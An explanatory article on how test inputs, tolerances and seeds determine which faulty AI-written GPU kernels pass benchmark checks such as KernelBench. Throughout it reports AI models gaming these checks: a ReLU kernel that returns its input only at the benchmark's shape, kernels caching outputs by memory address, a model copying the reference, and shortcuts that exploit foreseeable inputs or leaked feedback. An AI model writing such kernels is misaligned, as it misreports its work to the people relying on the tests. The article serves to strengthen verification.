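# Choosing test inputs to check AI-written tensor code

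## How AI-written tensor code is tested against a reference

Neural networks do nearly all their arithmetic on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. Kernels are small programs that do this arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). Each kernel computes one tensor operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or several fused together. Good kernels save time and electricity every time a model runs, but few engineers can write them, so AI developers have begun using language models to do it. These models now produce kernels far faster than people can review them. In response, *RESOLVE* (2026) proposes combining tests with formal proof.

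A program called the harness therefore does most of the reviewing. It runs the AI-written kernel (the candidate) and a trusted implementation of the same operation (the reference, usually PyTorch code) on the same inputs, and accepts the candidate if the two outputs are close enough. The harness tests only a few of the possible inputs, and *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs agree on every input. Which wrong kernels pass thus depends heavily on the input generator, the part of the harness that creates the test data.

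Much of this field builds on the KernelBench benchmark. When it appeared, the best models wrote correct kernels that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of its problems. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) write in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that by June 2026 most leading models passed most of the benchmark easily, and interest had moved to how fast the kernels run. Kernels still need to be tested for correctness, because a fast kernel is of little use if its output is wrong.

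### Threads, blocks and rounding

The CPU launches a kernel as a grid of blocks. Every block holds the same number of threads, at most 1,024 in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs. All threads run the same code, and each uses its own index to select which part of the output to compute.

Much of what can go wrong in a kernel is bookkeeping, such as launching enough threads to cover the output. Martínez and Sorensen give the example of a textbook matrix multiplication that uses one thread for each output cell. The launch code divides the number of cells by 1,024 to get the number of blocks and drops any remainder, so the kernel is correct only when the number of cells is a multiple of 1,024, as it is for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in KernelBench's first problem. For a 100 × 100 output, the code launches nine blocks, or 9,216 threads for 10,000 cells, and 784 cells never receive a value.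 Rounding the number of blocks up and having the surplus threads do nothing fixes the bug.

Rounding can make correct kernels disagree. A tensor's number format, or dtype, determines how many digits each operation keeps. FP32, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, FP16 keeps 11 and BF16 keeps only 8. In FP32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216 because the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice in separate steps leaves the total unchanged, while adding the two ones together first raises it by 2. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and GPU kernels split long sums among threads in many different ways.

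The differences can be large. Martínez and Sorensen ran a plain left-to-right multiplication on KernelBench's matrix-vector problem, and the output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. When they changed only the summation method, to Kahan summation, which carries the lost digits in a second variable, the largest difference fell to roughly 0.03.

Hardware is another source of disagreement. NVIDIA's TF32 mode speeds up FP32 multiplication by using only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa (the digits of the number, without its exponent). According to PyTorch's documentation, even multiplying a matrix by the identity may then change it. PyTorch leaves this mode off by default for matrix multiplication, but Triton, a language for writing kernels, turns it on for FP32 inputs on recent NVIDIA GPUs. Martínez and Sorensen found five Triton matrix multiplications that failed KernelBench's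 check for this reason alone, and all five passed once they set Triton to full precision.

A harness that required bit-identical outputs would reject many correct kernels. Exact comparison suits some operations, such as taking a maximum or replacing negative numbers with zero. Martínez and Sorensen formally verified their own kernels for KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems and could guarantee exact equality for 14 of them. For the other 86, they proved only that the result approximates the ideal one.

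### One KernelBench evaluation, step by step

KernelBench has 250 problems, made up of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 whole network architectures. Each problem is a file of PyTorch code. The class `Model` holds the reference, `get_inputs()` creates the tensors to run it on, and `get_init_inputs()` supplies the arguments for the class's constructor. In the simplest example, the reference adds two tensors of shape 1 × 128. `get_inputs()` fills both using `torch.randn`, which draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI model reads this file and writes a replacement class, `ModelNew`, with its own kernel.

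The harness compiles the candidate and stops testing it if it fails to compile or crashes. Otherwise, the harness calls `get_inputs()`, runs the reference (`Model`) and the candidate (`ModelNew`) on the returned tensors, and compares the shapes of the two outputs, then their values, using PyTorch's `torch.allclose` for the values. A kernel that computes nothing can pass this comparison if its output is placed in memory that still holds the reference's answer. The harness then repeats the comparison with new input values, and the candidate must pass every time.

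The benchmark deliberately keeps the shapes the same from draw to draw. The post that launched it, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench*, explains that the project wanted cheap, specialized kernels and did not require them to work at other sizes.

Published accounts disagree on the number of draws. Ouyang and colleagues used five, a cap they set to keep evaluation fast, and Sarkar (2026) repeats that figure in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Martínez and Sorensen describe a single draw for softmax, an operation that turns each row of a matrix into positive numbers with a sum of 1. The code doesn't fix the number. KernelBench's current README lists it as a parameter, `n_correctness`, and *evaluator.py*, a wrapper script from another project, passes its own value to the benchmark's checking program. The accounts may differ only because the caller can set the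 number of draws to one. A reported pass rate needs to be accompanied by the number of draws.

Accounts also differ on the distribution of the test inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the notes on a revised release, states that problems draw inputs from `torch.randn` by default and that users can swap in `rand_mix`, which picks among normal, uniform, heavy-tailed and strictly positive distributions. Yet Martínez and Sorensen, who worked with v0.1, report that its softmax problem draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Because each problem file has its own `get_inputs()`, the distribution for a particular problem can be confirmed only in its file.

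The last step is timing, for which the original harness ran each implementation three times to warm up and then timed 100 runs. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the candidate's. On small tensors, the fixed overhead of launching a kernel dominated the measurement, so v0.1 enlarged many problems until they took between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. The ReLU problem, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Timing and the correctness check both use inputs from `get_inputs()`, so enlarging them for timing also changed which errors the check can detect.

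### The comparison rule

Write *r* for one element of the reference's output and *c* for the matching element of the candidate's. KernelBench accepts the output if every pair satisfies

|r − c| ≤ atol + rtol·|c|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed amount, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which scales with the output. As Sarkar writes out, `torch.allclose` applies the relative term to its second argument. KernelBench puts the reference first and the candidate second, so the permitted error grows with the candidate's own output. This is odd for a test of the candidate, but the effect is slight. If the right answer is 100 and both tolerances are 0.01, the candidate's output can be up to 1.02 too high or 1.00 too low. If both tolerances are 0.0001, the two limits differ by no more than a few millionths.

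The size of the tolerances matters much more. Early in 2025, KernelBench set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. Stanford Scaling Intelligence called this threshold generous and justified it as a way to allow lower precision and alternative algorithms. Martínez and Sorensen report 0.0001 for FP32 in v0.1, but *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) still gave 0.01 as the common setting in August 2026. For comparison, drisspg (2025) lists the PyTorch defaults for FP32 as 0.00001 absolute and 0.0000013 relative, which are meant to allow only for rounding error.

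The absolute term keeps harmless rounding from failing the test near zero, where the relative term shrinks to almost nothing. But *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) observes that where the absolute term dominates, the test can miss relative errors of any size, so an output smaller than the tolerance can be completely wrong and still pass.

### When an input reveals a fault

For an input to reveal a fault, three things have to happen:

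1. The input makes the faulty code matter, so that some value inside the computation comes out wrong.
2. The error reaches the output.
3. The error in the output exceeds the tolerance.

A kernel that should add up *n* numbers but skips the last one still returns the right total when that number is zero, so no comparison rule can catch the fault on that input. More realistically, a kernel might skip the last element only when *n* is not a multiple of the block size. A harness that always tests *n* = 1,024 with blocks of 256 threads would then never trigger the fault, whatever input values it draws.

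Now suppose the last number is not zero, but the kernel also applies ReLU to the total, which replaces it with zero if it is negative. If the correct total is −40 and the faulty one is −41, both outputs are zero, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

Even an error that survives to the output has to be larger than the comparison rule permits. For the plain sum, without ReLU, the arithmetic is easy to do (leaving rounding aside):

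| Numbers to add | Tolerances | Typical permitted error | How often the skipped element goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | about half of all draws |
| 100, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | about 1 draw in 200 |
| 1,000,000, normal | 0.0001 | 0.08 | about 1 draw in 16 |
| 1,000,000, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.0001 | 50 | always |

With 100 uniform numbers and the old tolerance, five independent draws would all miss the fault only about 3% of the time, so repeating the test works fairly well. With a million uniform numbers, repeating it doesn't help, because the total is near 500,000, the rule permits an error of about 50, and the missing element can never exceed 1. Normal values work far better at the same size because positive and negative numbers largely cancel, which keeps both the total and the relative term of the tolerance small.

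To support their choice of five random inputs, Ouyang and colleagues took 100 generated kernels and compared the verdict after five inputs with the verdict after 100. Fifty kernels passed every time. Nineteen gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. This is good evidence that, for those kernels, another 95 inputs from the same input generator added nothing. It does not rule out faults in some of the fifty that inputs from this generator never expose at the tested shape.

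### Why selection makes weak inputs more costly

A weak test input is more likely to let a faulty kernel through when an AI system writes the code than when a programmer writes one kernel and tests it once. AI systems rarely stop at one attempt, and a search program may generate hundreds of candidates for one problem and keep the fastest that passes. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way the inputs cannot reveal, the chance that 100 independent candidates include at least one such kernel is about 63%. That kernel is also more likely to be the fastest if its fault is that it skips work. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepts a softmax kernel that leaves out half of its output positions, which takes less time than writing them all.

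Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, builds the same preference into the model itself. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA kernels with the score

S = 0.3·[correct] + (T_baseline / T_kernel)·[correct]

where [correct] is 1 if the kernel passes the harness and 0 if it does not, and the fraction is the speedup over PyTorch. In the simpler of their two training schemes the model writes 16 kernels for a problem, and each kernel's reward is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Imagine fifteen correct kernels that run at PyTorch's speed and score 1.3 each, and one faulty kernel that passes, runs twice as fast and scores 2.3. The faulty kernel gets a reward of about +3.9. The correct ones get about −0.26, so the training step makes the model *less* likely to write kernels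 like them. Had the inputs revealed the fault, the faulty kernel would have scored 0 and every sign would be reversed.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the pressure to game the tests is real. Baronio and colleagues saw their model copy the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, and they added strict rules against such tricks. The KernelBench maintainers' notes in *Evaluation* warn that models exploit loopholes, especially during reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Stanford Scaling Intelligence adds that new exploits appear after each patch and are often harder to detect.

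How many wrong kernels pass testing depends on what counts as wrong. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited six existing checking programs and found that, among the accepted kernels on which the audit could reach a verdict, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed it. Those failures include forbidden library calls and misleading timings as well as wrong numerical results, and some of the kernels were built as controls, so the range is not an error rate for ordinary use. Shah and Shrestha focused more on outputs, running a stricter set of checks on 2,638 kernels that another system's harness had already accepted. The standard test passed 1,487 kernels that the stricter checks rejected, while the stricter checks passed 14 that the standard test rejected. Some of the stricter checks use infinities and other inputs that a kernel's author may never have meant to support, so the count of faulty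 kernels is too high for anyone who doesn't need those inputs to work. The kernels came from a public collection of fine-tuning examples, so kernel-writing systems trained on it would learn from the faulty ones too.

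## Fixed seeds, repeated draws and inputs known in advance

The simplest way to catch more faulty kernels is to run each one on more inputs. How well this works depends on how varied the inputs are and whether the kernel's author could foresee them. A thousand random inputs can still lack variety if they are all positive and the same size, and new random numbers on every run are still partly predictable if the author knows their range.

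Benchmark descriptions tend to include the number of inputs but less detail about their variety. Sarkar notes that the main kernel benchmarks use different numbers of inputs, but all fix the shape, dtype and tolerance for each kernel.

### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a faulty kernel gives an output outside the tolerance on a fraction *p* of the inputs the generator can produce. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss the fault is (1 − p)^n.

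| Number of draws | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 100% |

The original KernelBench uses five draws, which will more often than not miss a fault that shows on a tenth of all inputs. If a fault shows on a fraction p of inputs, getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes roughly 3/p draws (29 for p = 0.1 and about 3,000 for p = 0.001). Five passes rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that show on more than about 45% of inputs. That threshold falls to about 9% with 32 passes and 0.3% with 1,000.

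When p is zero, the number of draws makes no difference. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that use inputs between 0 and 1. Deleting a ReLU has no effect on such inputs, because ReLU only changes negative numbers. A softmax kernel can also leave out the step that subtracts the largest value before taking exponentials. That step prevents overflow, and the exponential of a number below 1 is far too small to overflow.

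A draw is a whole tensor, so *p* can be high even for a fault that few numbers trigger. KernelBench's ReLU problem uses a 4,096 × 393,216 tensor, which holds about 1.6 billion numbers. A fault that affects one value in a million would occur about 1,600 times in one draw. For kernels that process each number separately, *p* is therefore usually close to 1 or exactly 0. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that passed on some of their 100 inputs and failed on others.

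Some faults appear on only some random draws. Du and colleagues planted faults in kernels, and one of them affects argmax, which returns the position of the largest value. The faulty version fails only when the largest value is in the last row. In a single column of 4,096 random numbers, this happens once in 4,096 draws on average, so 1,000 draws would catch the fault only about 22% of the time. An input with a very large number in the last row catches it on the first run.

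Choosing inputs this way can replace a lot of repetition. Du and colleagues tested different sets of inputs on 7,384 planted faults. Five random inputs per problem detected 83.1% of the faults, and two chosen inputs detected 98.0%. The researchers had chosen those two inputs using the same faults, so they also chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, where two inputs still detected 94.8%. All of these percentages somewhat overstate detection because they cover only faults for which the researchers had found at least one input that worked.

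Ordinary random inputs are still worth keeping. In the same experiment, they were the only inputs that detected 90 of the faults. If most of a tensor is zero, a kernel that reads from the wrong position will usually read another zero, so the output doesn't change.

Newer benchmarks use more varied inputs. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tests each kernel on normally distributed inputs and again with outliers that appear with probability 0.1% and are 50 times larger. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines different settings of an operation with different shapes, dtypes and memory layouts, and a kernel must pass every combination.

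### Why a few random draws can be enough for polynomials

A few random draws can be strong evidence against every possible fault when both programs compute polynomials and the arithmetic is exact. The integers modulo a prime number *q* are a convenient choice for exact arithmetic because they form a finite field, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided without rounding.

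Let P and Q be the polynomials the two programs compute. If they differ, P − Q is a nonzero polynomial of some degree *d*. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma states that if we choose every variable at random from a field of *q* elements, the chance that P − Q is zero is at most d/q. The chance that the two programs agree on all *n* independent draws is therefore at most (d/q)^n. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (2018) uses this test as an example of how repetition makes a randomized method reliable.

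Matrix multiplication shows how strong the bound is. Each output is a sum of products of two inputs, so its degree is 2. If a faulty program leaves out one product, a·b, from one of these sums, its output differs from the correct one by a·b, which is zero only if *a* or *b* is zero. Modulo the prime 1,000,003, this happens in about two draws per million, and in two consecutive draws about four times in a trillion. As long as *d* is much smaller than *q*, no fault can have a *p* near zero.

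*Mirage* (2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of a tensor program and compares each with the original on random inputs from finite fields. The outputs must be identical, and the system repeats the test several times. The guarantee covers operations that are linear in each of their inputs, and limited use of exponentials. Finite-field arithmetic has no rounding, so a correct program always passes.

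A normal kernel test loses this guarantee in several ways. A program with branches can compute one polynomial on some inputs and a different one on others. A kernel without its ReLU can therefore match the reference on the entire range from 0 to 1, whereas two different polynomials in one variable can agree at only a limited number of points. A kernel also contains a branch if it does the real work only when its input passes some check.

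Rounding causes a different problem, because the harness has to allow a tolerance. The lemma limits the chance that the difference is exactly zero, but not the chance that it is small enough to pass. Suppose the reference returns *x*, the candidate returns *x* + 0.001*y*, both inputs are between 0 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.01. The candidate passes on every draw, even though the two formulas give the same answer only when *y* is zero.

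Ouyang and colleagues argued that random testing suits AI kernels particularly well because their control flow is simple. This is a fair point for operations like plain matrix multiplication, which is nearly a polynomial. It is less convincing for kernels with ReLU, maxima or special code for the edges of a tensor, and it doesn't apply when the kernel's author adds branches to get past the test.

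### Five draws against 32

In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 838 AI-written CUDA kernels from three public collections with both five and 32 draws of random inputs from the benchmark's own generator. Five draws flagged 177 kernels, and 32 draws flagged 179. The 32-draw test flagged three new kernels but missed one that the five-draw test had flagged, which can happen because the two tests used different seeds. The 32-draw test took about 3.5 times as much GPU time.

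If many of these kernels had faults with p = 0.1, the gap would have been much larger, because five draws would flag about 41 of every 100 such kernels and 32 draws would flag about 97. The result therefore suggests that very few of the 838 had faults of this kind. It is weaker evidence about rarer faults, because 32 draws would flag only about three in 100 kernels with p = 0.001. Dozens of such kernels could be in the collection without changing the totals much.

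Dividing the same 32 runs among eight distributions of values flagged 289 kernels. Varying the distribution helped far more here than repeating draws. A flagged kernel is not always faulty, though, because some only failed to load or run in the test environment.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels, and it is the most extreme case of repetition. According to Martínez and Sorensen, its harness checks each kernel on 1,000 random inputs. In principle this is a real improvement over five, because 1,000 inputs would catch a fault with p = 0.001 about 63% of the time. Direct evidence of what the extra inputs caught is hard to find.

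KernelMutate provides indirect evidence about the 1,000-input check, because 85 of its kernels came from CUDA-L1. Five random draws flagged 17 of these, and 32 draws also flagged 17. A more varied set of tests flagged 30. Of the 13 additional kernels, nine failed in ordinary FP32 and four failed only in lower-precision formats. KernelMutate applied its own tolerance and ran on its own hardware, so the 17 failures don't prove that the 1,000-input check was faulty. The other 13 are stronger evidence, because they passed the random draws under KernelMutate's rules too.

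One of them replaces ReLU with PyTorch's in-place version, which overwrites the negative numbers in the input tensor, while the reference leaves its input unchanged. If the input has no negative numbers, nothing is overwritten, and testing a thousand such draws would reveal no more than testing one. Li and colleagues don't treat this as a bug in the custom CUDA code, but it would matter to any program that used the input again.

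### What a fixed seed allows, and what it is good for

A seed determines every number that a random generator will produce. If a harness uses the same seed for every evaluation, it tests every kernel on the same inputs, and a kernel can pass by returning stored answers. This is trivial for some operations, such as a loss function that reduces a whole tensor to one number, because the kernel only has to return a constant. A related mistake is to reset the generator to the same seed before every draw, which makes every draw produce the same input.

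During training, the CUDA-L1 model learned to write kernels that saved each output under the memory address of its input and returned it when a later input had the same address. The comparison with the reference should have caught this, but in a few cases the old output was within the tolerance of the new one. Extra draws help when the correct output varies, because each new input is another chance for the stored output to fall outside the tolerance.

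In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the AI agent Twinkle describes its entry in a public competition, on a leaderboard run by GPU MODE, a community for GPU programmers. The entry reached first place with a time of about 1,203 microseconds, compared with 7,100 for second place. It relied on caching and has since come off the leaderboard.

Checking the output on new inputs doesn't fully prevent caching if the harness then measures speed on tensors the kernel has already processed. The kernel can compute the correct result once and return the saved copy in every timed run. The timed runs therefore need new values too, and the harness should check some of their outputs. Giving the kernel and the reference the same values keeps the speed comparison fair.

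Fixed seeds also let accidental faults go undetected for longer. A kernel with a fault that shows on a tenth of inputs has a 59% chance of passing five draws. If those five inputs never change, a kernel that passes once will pass every time. With new inputs for each evaluation, it would pass ten evaluations in a row only about 0.5% of the time. This matters for search programs and reinforcement learning, which may return to the same kernel or trick repeatedly.

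Still, controlling the seed is useful. Someone fixing a faulty kernel needs to reproduce the input that made it fail, and *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) calls for recording seeds for the same general reason. Seeds also allow comparisons between machines. Sarkar ran the same seeded tests on five types of GPU, and on each one the tests caught all ten planted bugs and accepted all 16 correct kernels.

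A harness can have both advantages if it draws a new seed for each evaluation and writes it to a log. GPU MODE's *cuda creations*, a guide for people who set up competitions, recommends passing a seed to the input generator so that inputs are random but reproducible. A few details decide whether this works:

- The harness should pick the seed after the author has submitted the code. Otherwise the author may be able to work out the inputs.
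- The candidate's code should have no access to the seed. KernelBench candidates are Python modules, and code running in the same process as the harness could read the state of the random generator or reset it.
- The log should include the software version and the device, because the same seed can give different numbers on a different version of PyTorch or on a CPU instead of a GPU. Saving the tensors that caused a failure is safer still, if they aren't too large.
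- When a training method compares several candidates for the same problem, they should all get the same seed, so that luck with the inputs doesn't decide which one earns the reward. The next round can use a new one.

Using new seeds for each evaluation will change some verdicts. This is inconvenient but useful, because a kernel that passes one evaluation and fails another probably has a fault with a small *p*, or an error close to the tolerance. The failing seed can then become a permanent test alongside the new ones.

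### When the author can foresee the inputs

A fresh seed hides the exact numbers but not the range they come from or the shape of the tensor. In KernelBench, the AI model can read both because the standard prompt includes the `get_inputs()` function (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *KernelBench-Verified*).

If a fault is an honest mistake, *p* depends on luck, and reasonably varied inputs have some chance of triggering the fault. But an author who knows the input generator can choose a shortcut that fails only on inputs the generator never produces, making *p* exactly zero. For the ReLU problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if the tensor has the benchmark's exact dimensions, which is correct for the positive numbers the benchmark uses. For any other shape, the kernel runs a proper ReLU, so testing it on other shapes would not reveal the fault.

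Martínez and Sorensen conclude from problems like this that no amount of testing is adequate against an adversarial author, and that AI-written kernels should come with formal proofs. Zhang and colleagues instead added hidden tests with inputs that the model had not seen. These tests use four fixed versions of each problem's inputs: the original, one multiplied by 3, one multiplied by 0.01 and one with the signs reversed.

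### The audit of 453 fast kernels

To find faulty kernels that the hidden tests had missed, Zhang and colleagues examined 453 kernels that had passed those tests and ran faster than PyTorch. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, separately judged whether each kernel computed the same function as the reference. Each model received the reference, the kernel's source code and its measured speed and memory use.

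Both judges flagged six kernels. The researchers then reviewed these by hand and decided that two were legitimate, because they had only fixed the length of a loop to match the size given in the problem. They considered the other four genuine hacks:

| Operation | What the kernel did | Why it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, averaged over 32,768 × 32,768 predictions | Matched each target to a row instead of a column | The average of about a billion random terms hardly changed |
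| Cumulative product | Stopped once the running product reached zero and left the remaining outputs at zero | Products of many numbers below 1 quickly become too small for FP32 |
| NetVLAD, which combines image features into one vector | Replaced the final normalization with the constant 1/√32 | The constant is right as long as none of the 32 clusters is empty |
| LSTM, a network that processes sequences | Started from zeros instead of a random state | The starting state had almost no effect after 512 steps |

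The hinge loss kernel is plainly wrong. The cumulative product kernel is debatable, because zero times any finite number is still zero, so it gives the right answer on all finite inputs. But its speed doesn't carry over to other data, since it ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch by skipping nearly all the work. The hidden test with larger numbers might have exposed how its speed depends on the data if it had measured speed, but the harness dropped that version here because the reference's own output was not finite. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the LSTM case borderline.

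The four kernels out of 453 (0.9%) include only those that both judges flagged, and the judges rarely agreed. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly over NaN and other edge cases that a user may not care about. Claude alone flagged eight. According to Zhang and colleagues, those eight contain incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions and happened to stay within the tolerance on the hidden tests. If so, they are wrong too, even if nobody meant them as hacks, and including them would raise the total to 12, or 2.6%. There may be others that neither judge noticed.

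### Writing kernels without seeing the test inputs

For the four problems with genuine hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed `get_inputs()`, `get_init_inputs()` and all specific sizes from the prompt, then asked the models to try again. This left the reference code, with comments naming the dimensions of each input, such as batch size and sequence length. The harness still tested the new kernels on the full problem, and none of them used the earlier shortcuts.

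This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that hiding the inputs made the difference. There were only four problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison in which the models retried the original prompt. A model that confused rows with columns once might well have got it right on a second attempt. The researchers did not extend the method to the whole benchmark because someone has to write the comments for each problem by hand.

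Hiding everything can also make kernels slower. If a kernel's author knows that a loop will always run 64 times, the compiler can unroll it and keep the intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly for this reason. They consider it legitimate to optimize for known shapes, but think a correct kernel should not need to know the values. A sensible compromise would be to put the shapes in the prompt and leave out how the harness generates the values. Even then, a model may have seen KernelBench's public files during training.

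Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could also anticipate the hidden tests, because the four versions of these tests are fixed. They suggest having an AI model read each kernel, look for assumptions such as "all inputs are positive" and write inputs to break them. Such tests would be much harder for a kernel's author to predict, but they would make each evaluation more expensive.

Hidden tests can also leak through feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one turn per attempt and no test results. They warn that in systems that let a model revise its kernel, revealing which hidden test failed could allow the model to adjust the output for that test without fixing the bug. For example, if the feedback shows that a ReLU shortcut failed on negated inputs, the model could add a check for tensors that begin with a negative number.

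Withholding all feedback would greatly reduce the number of problems a model solves. On KernelGenBench, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 57% of the problems when it had five attempts at each and no feedback from running its code. Working as an agent in Claude Code, with such feedback, it solved 87%. The agent had other advantages, including tools and many more steps, so feedback doesn't account for the whole gap.

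A harness can avoid much of the conflict by keeping two sets of tests. The model receives detailed results from the first set while it works, and the second set decides whether the finished kernel is accepted. If a kernel fails the second set, the harness should give the model as little information as possible and use new inputs next time. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* describes a version of this method for tensor sizes. The software generates additional shapes for the final evaluation and stores them in a folder that it excludes from the shared code repository, so that nobody publishes them by accident.

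## Input values that hide errors of sign and magnitude

According to Zhang and colleagues, KernelBench's standard check draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) describes uniform values at one fixed shape as the usual default for testing AI-written kernels . Uniform draws from this range leave out:

- Negative numbers, which many operations treat differently from positive ones.
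- Numbers above 1, where some functions flatten out and exponentials grow quickly.
- Tensors in which every number is tiny. A uniform draw contains some numbers near zero, but the average or variance of a long row is never close to zero.
- Structure, such as one row with much larger values than the others. In a uniform draw, all long rows have nearly the same average and spread.

Some older KernelBench problems used a wider range of inputs. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI's public collection of AI-written kernels, includes an older version of the sigmoid problem that used `torch.randn`, so about half of its inputs were negative. The collection's older version of the mean squared error problem also used normally distributed values. The current versions of the ReLU and mean squared error problems are much larger and use `torch.rand`, which never returns a negative number.

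### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returns its input unchanged at the benchmark's exact shape and runs a proper ReLU at any other shape. This shortcut gives correct output only because the benchmark's inputs include no negative numbers. The standard check accepted the kernel and measured a speedup of 374×, the highest that Zhang and colleagues saw on the benchmark. When they reversed the signs of the inputs, the correct output was zero everywhere, but the kernel's output was wrong by as much as 1.0.

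The harness can catch such a shortcut only by changing the values while keeping the original shape. Zhang and colleagues consider the correct code for other shapes evidence of deliberate reward hacking. This reading is reasonable, since an honest mistake about ReLU would not explain why the code is correct for other shapes.

The measured speed alone was suspicious. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends comparing a kernel's time with the limits of the hardware. The ReLU tensor holds about 1.6 billion FP32 numbers, so reading it and writing a new one moves about 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU used here, an H200, can move at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a kernel that did all the work to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second. But this check only catches kernels that are impossibly fast, so it can miss one that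 skips a third of its work.

### Four versions of every input

In Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests, each of the four versions targets different faults:

| Version | Range, if the original is uniform | Faults it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 to 1 | Basic errors |
| × 3 | 0 to 3 | Overflow in approximations of exponentials and tanh, rounding errors that build up in long sums |
| × 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Underflow before a logarithm, division by a very small variance |
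| × −1 | −1 to 0 | Missing code for negative numbers, shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

The multiplication applies only to floating-point tensors, so indices and other integers keep their values. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. Some operations make no sense on the altered inputs, so the harness first runs the reference on each version and drops any version that produces an error or a non-finite value. This removed only two of the 1,000 combinations of problem and version. A kernel must pass on all the remaining versions, and the harness measures its speed on the original inputs.

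Inputs with small values are useful for testing ε, a small constant that normalization operations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A typical ε is 0.00001. Uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so leaving out ε changes the normalized output by less than 0.01%. Multiplying these inputs by 0.01 reduces their variance to about 0.0000083, which is smaller than ε, so leaving out ε makes the output 48% too large.

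The next table shows the same reasoning applied to five simple faults, assuming a large tensor and a tolerance of 0.001. The last column adds normally distributed inputs from `torch.randn`. Hardtanh clamps values to the range −1 to 1. Hard sigmoid is 0 up to −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 3, and stays at 1 after that.

| Fault | 0 to 1 | × 3 | × 0.01 | × −1 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
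| ReLU returns its input | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Hardtanh returns its input | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Normalization leaves out ε | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Hard sigmoid continues the straight line forever | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| ReLU looks only at the sign of the first number, then returns either the whole input or all zeros | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

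These inputs miss the last two faults because the largest hidden value is just below 3 and no version of the inputs mixes positive and negative numbers. Normal inputs catch both but miss the normalization fault, so neither set can replace the other.

### What the hidden tests caught

Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven AI models, which had five attempts at each problem. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Of these, 26 were single operations, seven were short sequences of operations and two were whole networks. This pattern makes sense because a kernel can skip ReLU without changing the output when all the inputs are positive, while a network with many layers usually produces negative numbers in its intermediate results even if its inputs are positive.

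A problem counts among the 35 (14%) if any of the seven models wrote even one faulty kernel for it, so 14% is not the error rate for kernels. Some failures may also be false alarms, because tripling the inputs can triple a correct kernel's rounding error while the absolute tolerance stays at 0.001.

Negating the inputs caught the most faults for every model. About 30% of the failures it caught also appeared on the tripled or shrunken inputs. Those two versions mostly caught numerical errors, not shortcuts. A harness that can run only one extra version should therefore use negated inputs, at least for problems that otherwise use positive numbers.

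When the hidden tests removed these kernels, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations fell from 1.37× to 1.17× over the same PyTorch baseline. The average is a geometric mean, and a single result of 374× among 100 problems raises such a mean by about 6%. The share of problems solved is much less sensitive, because a problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct. GPT-5.5 still solved 99% of the single-operation problems under the hidden tests.

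### The one-pass variance formula

Errors of magnitude can also come from a formula that is correct on paper. Normalization operations subtract the mean from each number and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The direct way to compute a variance is to find the mean first, then average the squared distances from it. This requires two passes over the data. The variance also equals

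E[X²] − E[X]²

where E stands for the average. A kernel can collect both averages in one pass, which saves time on large tensors.

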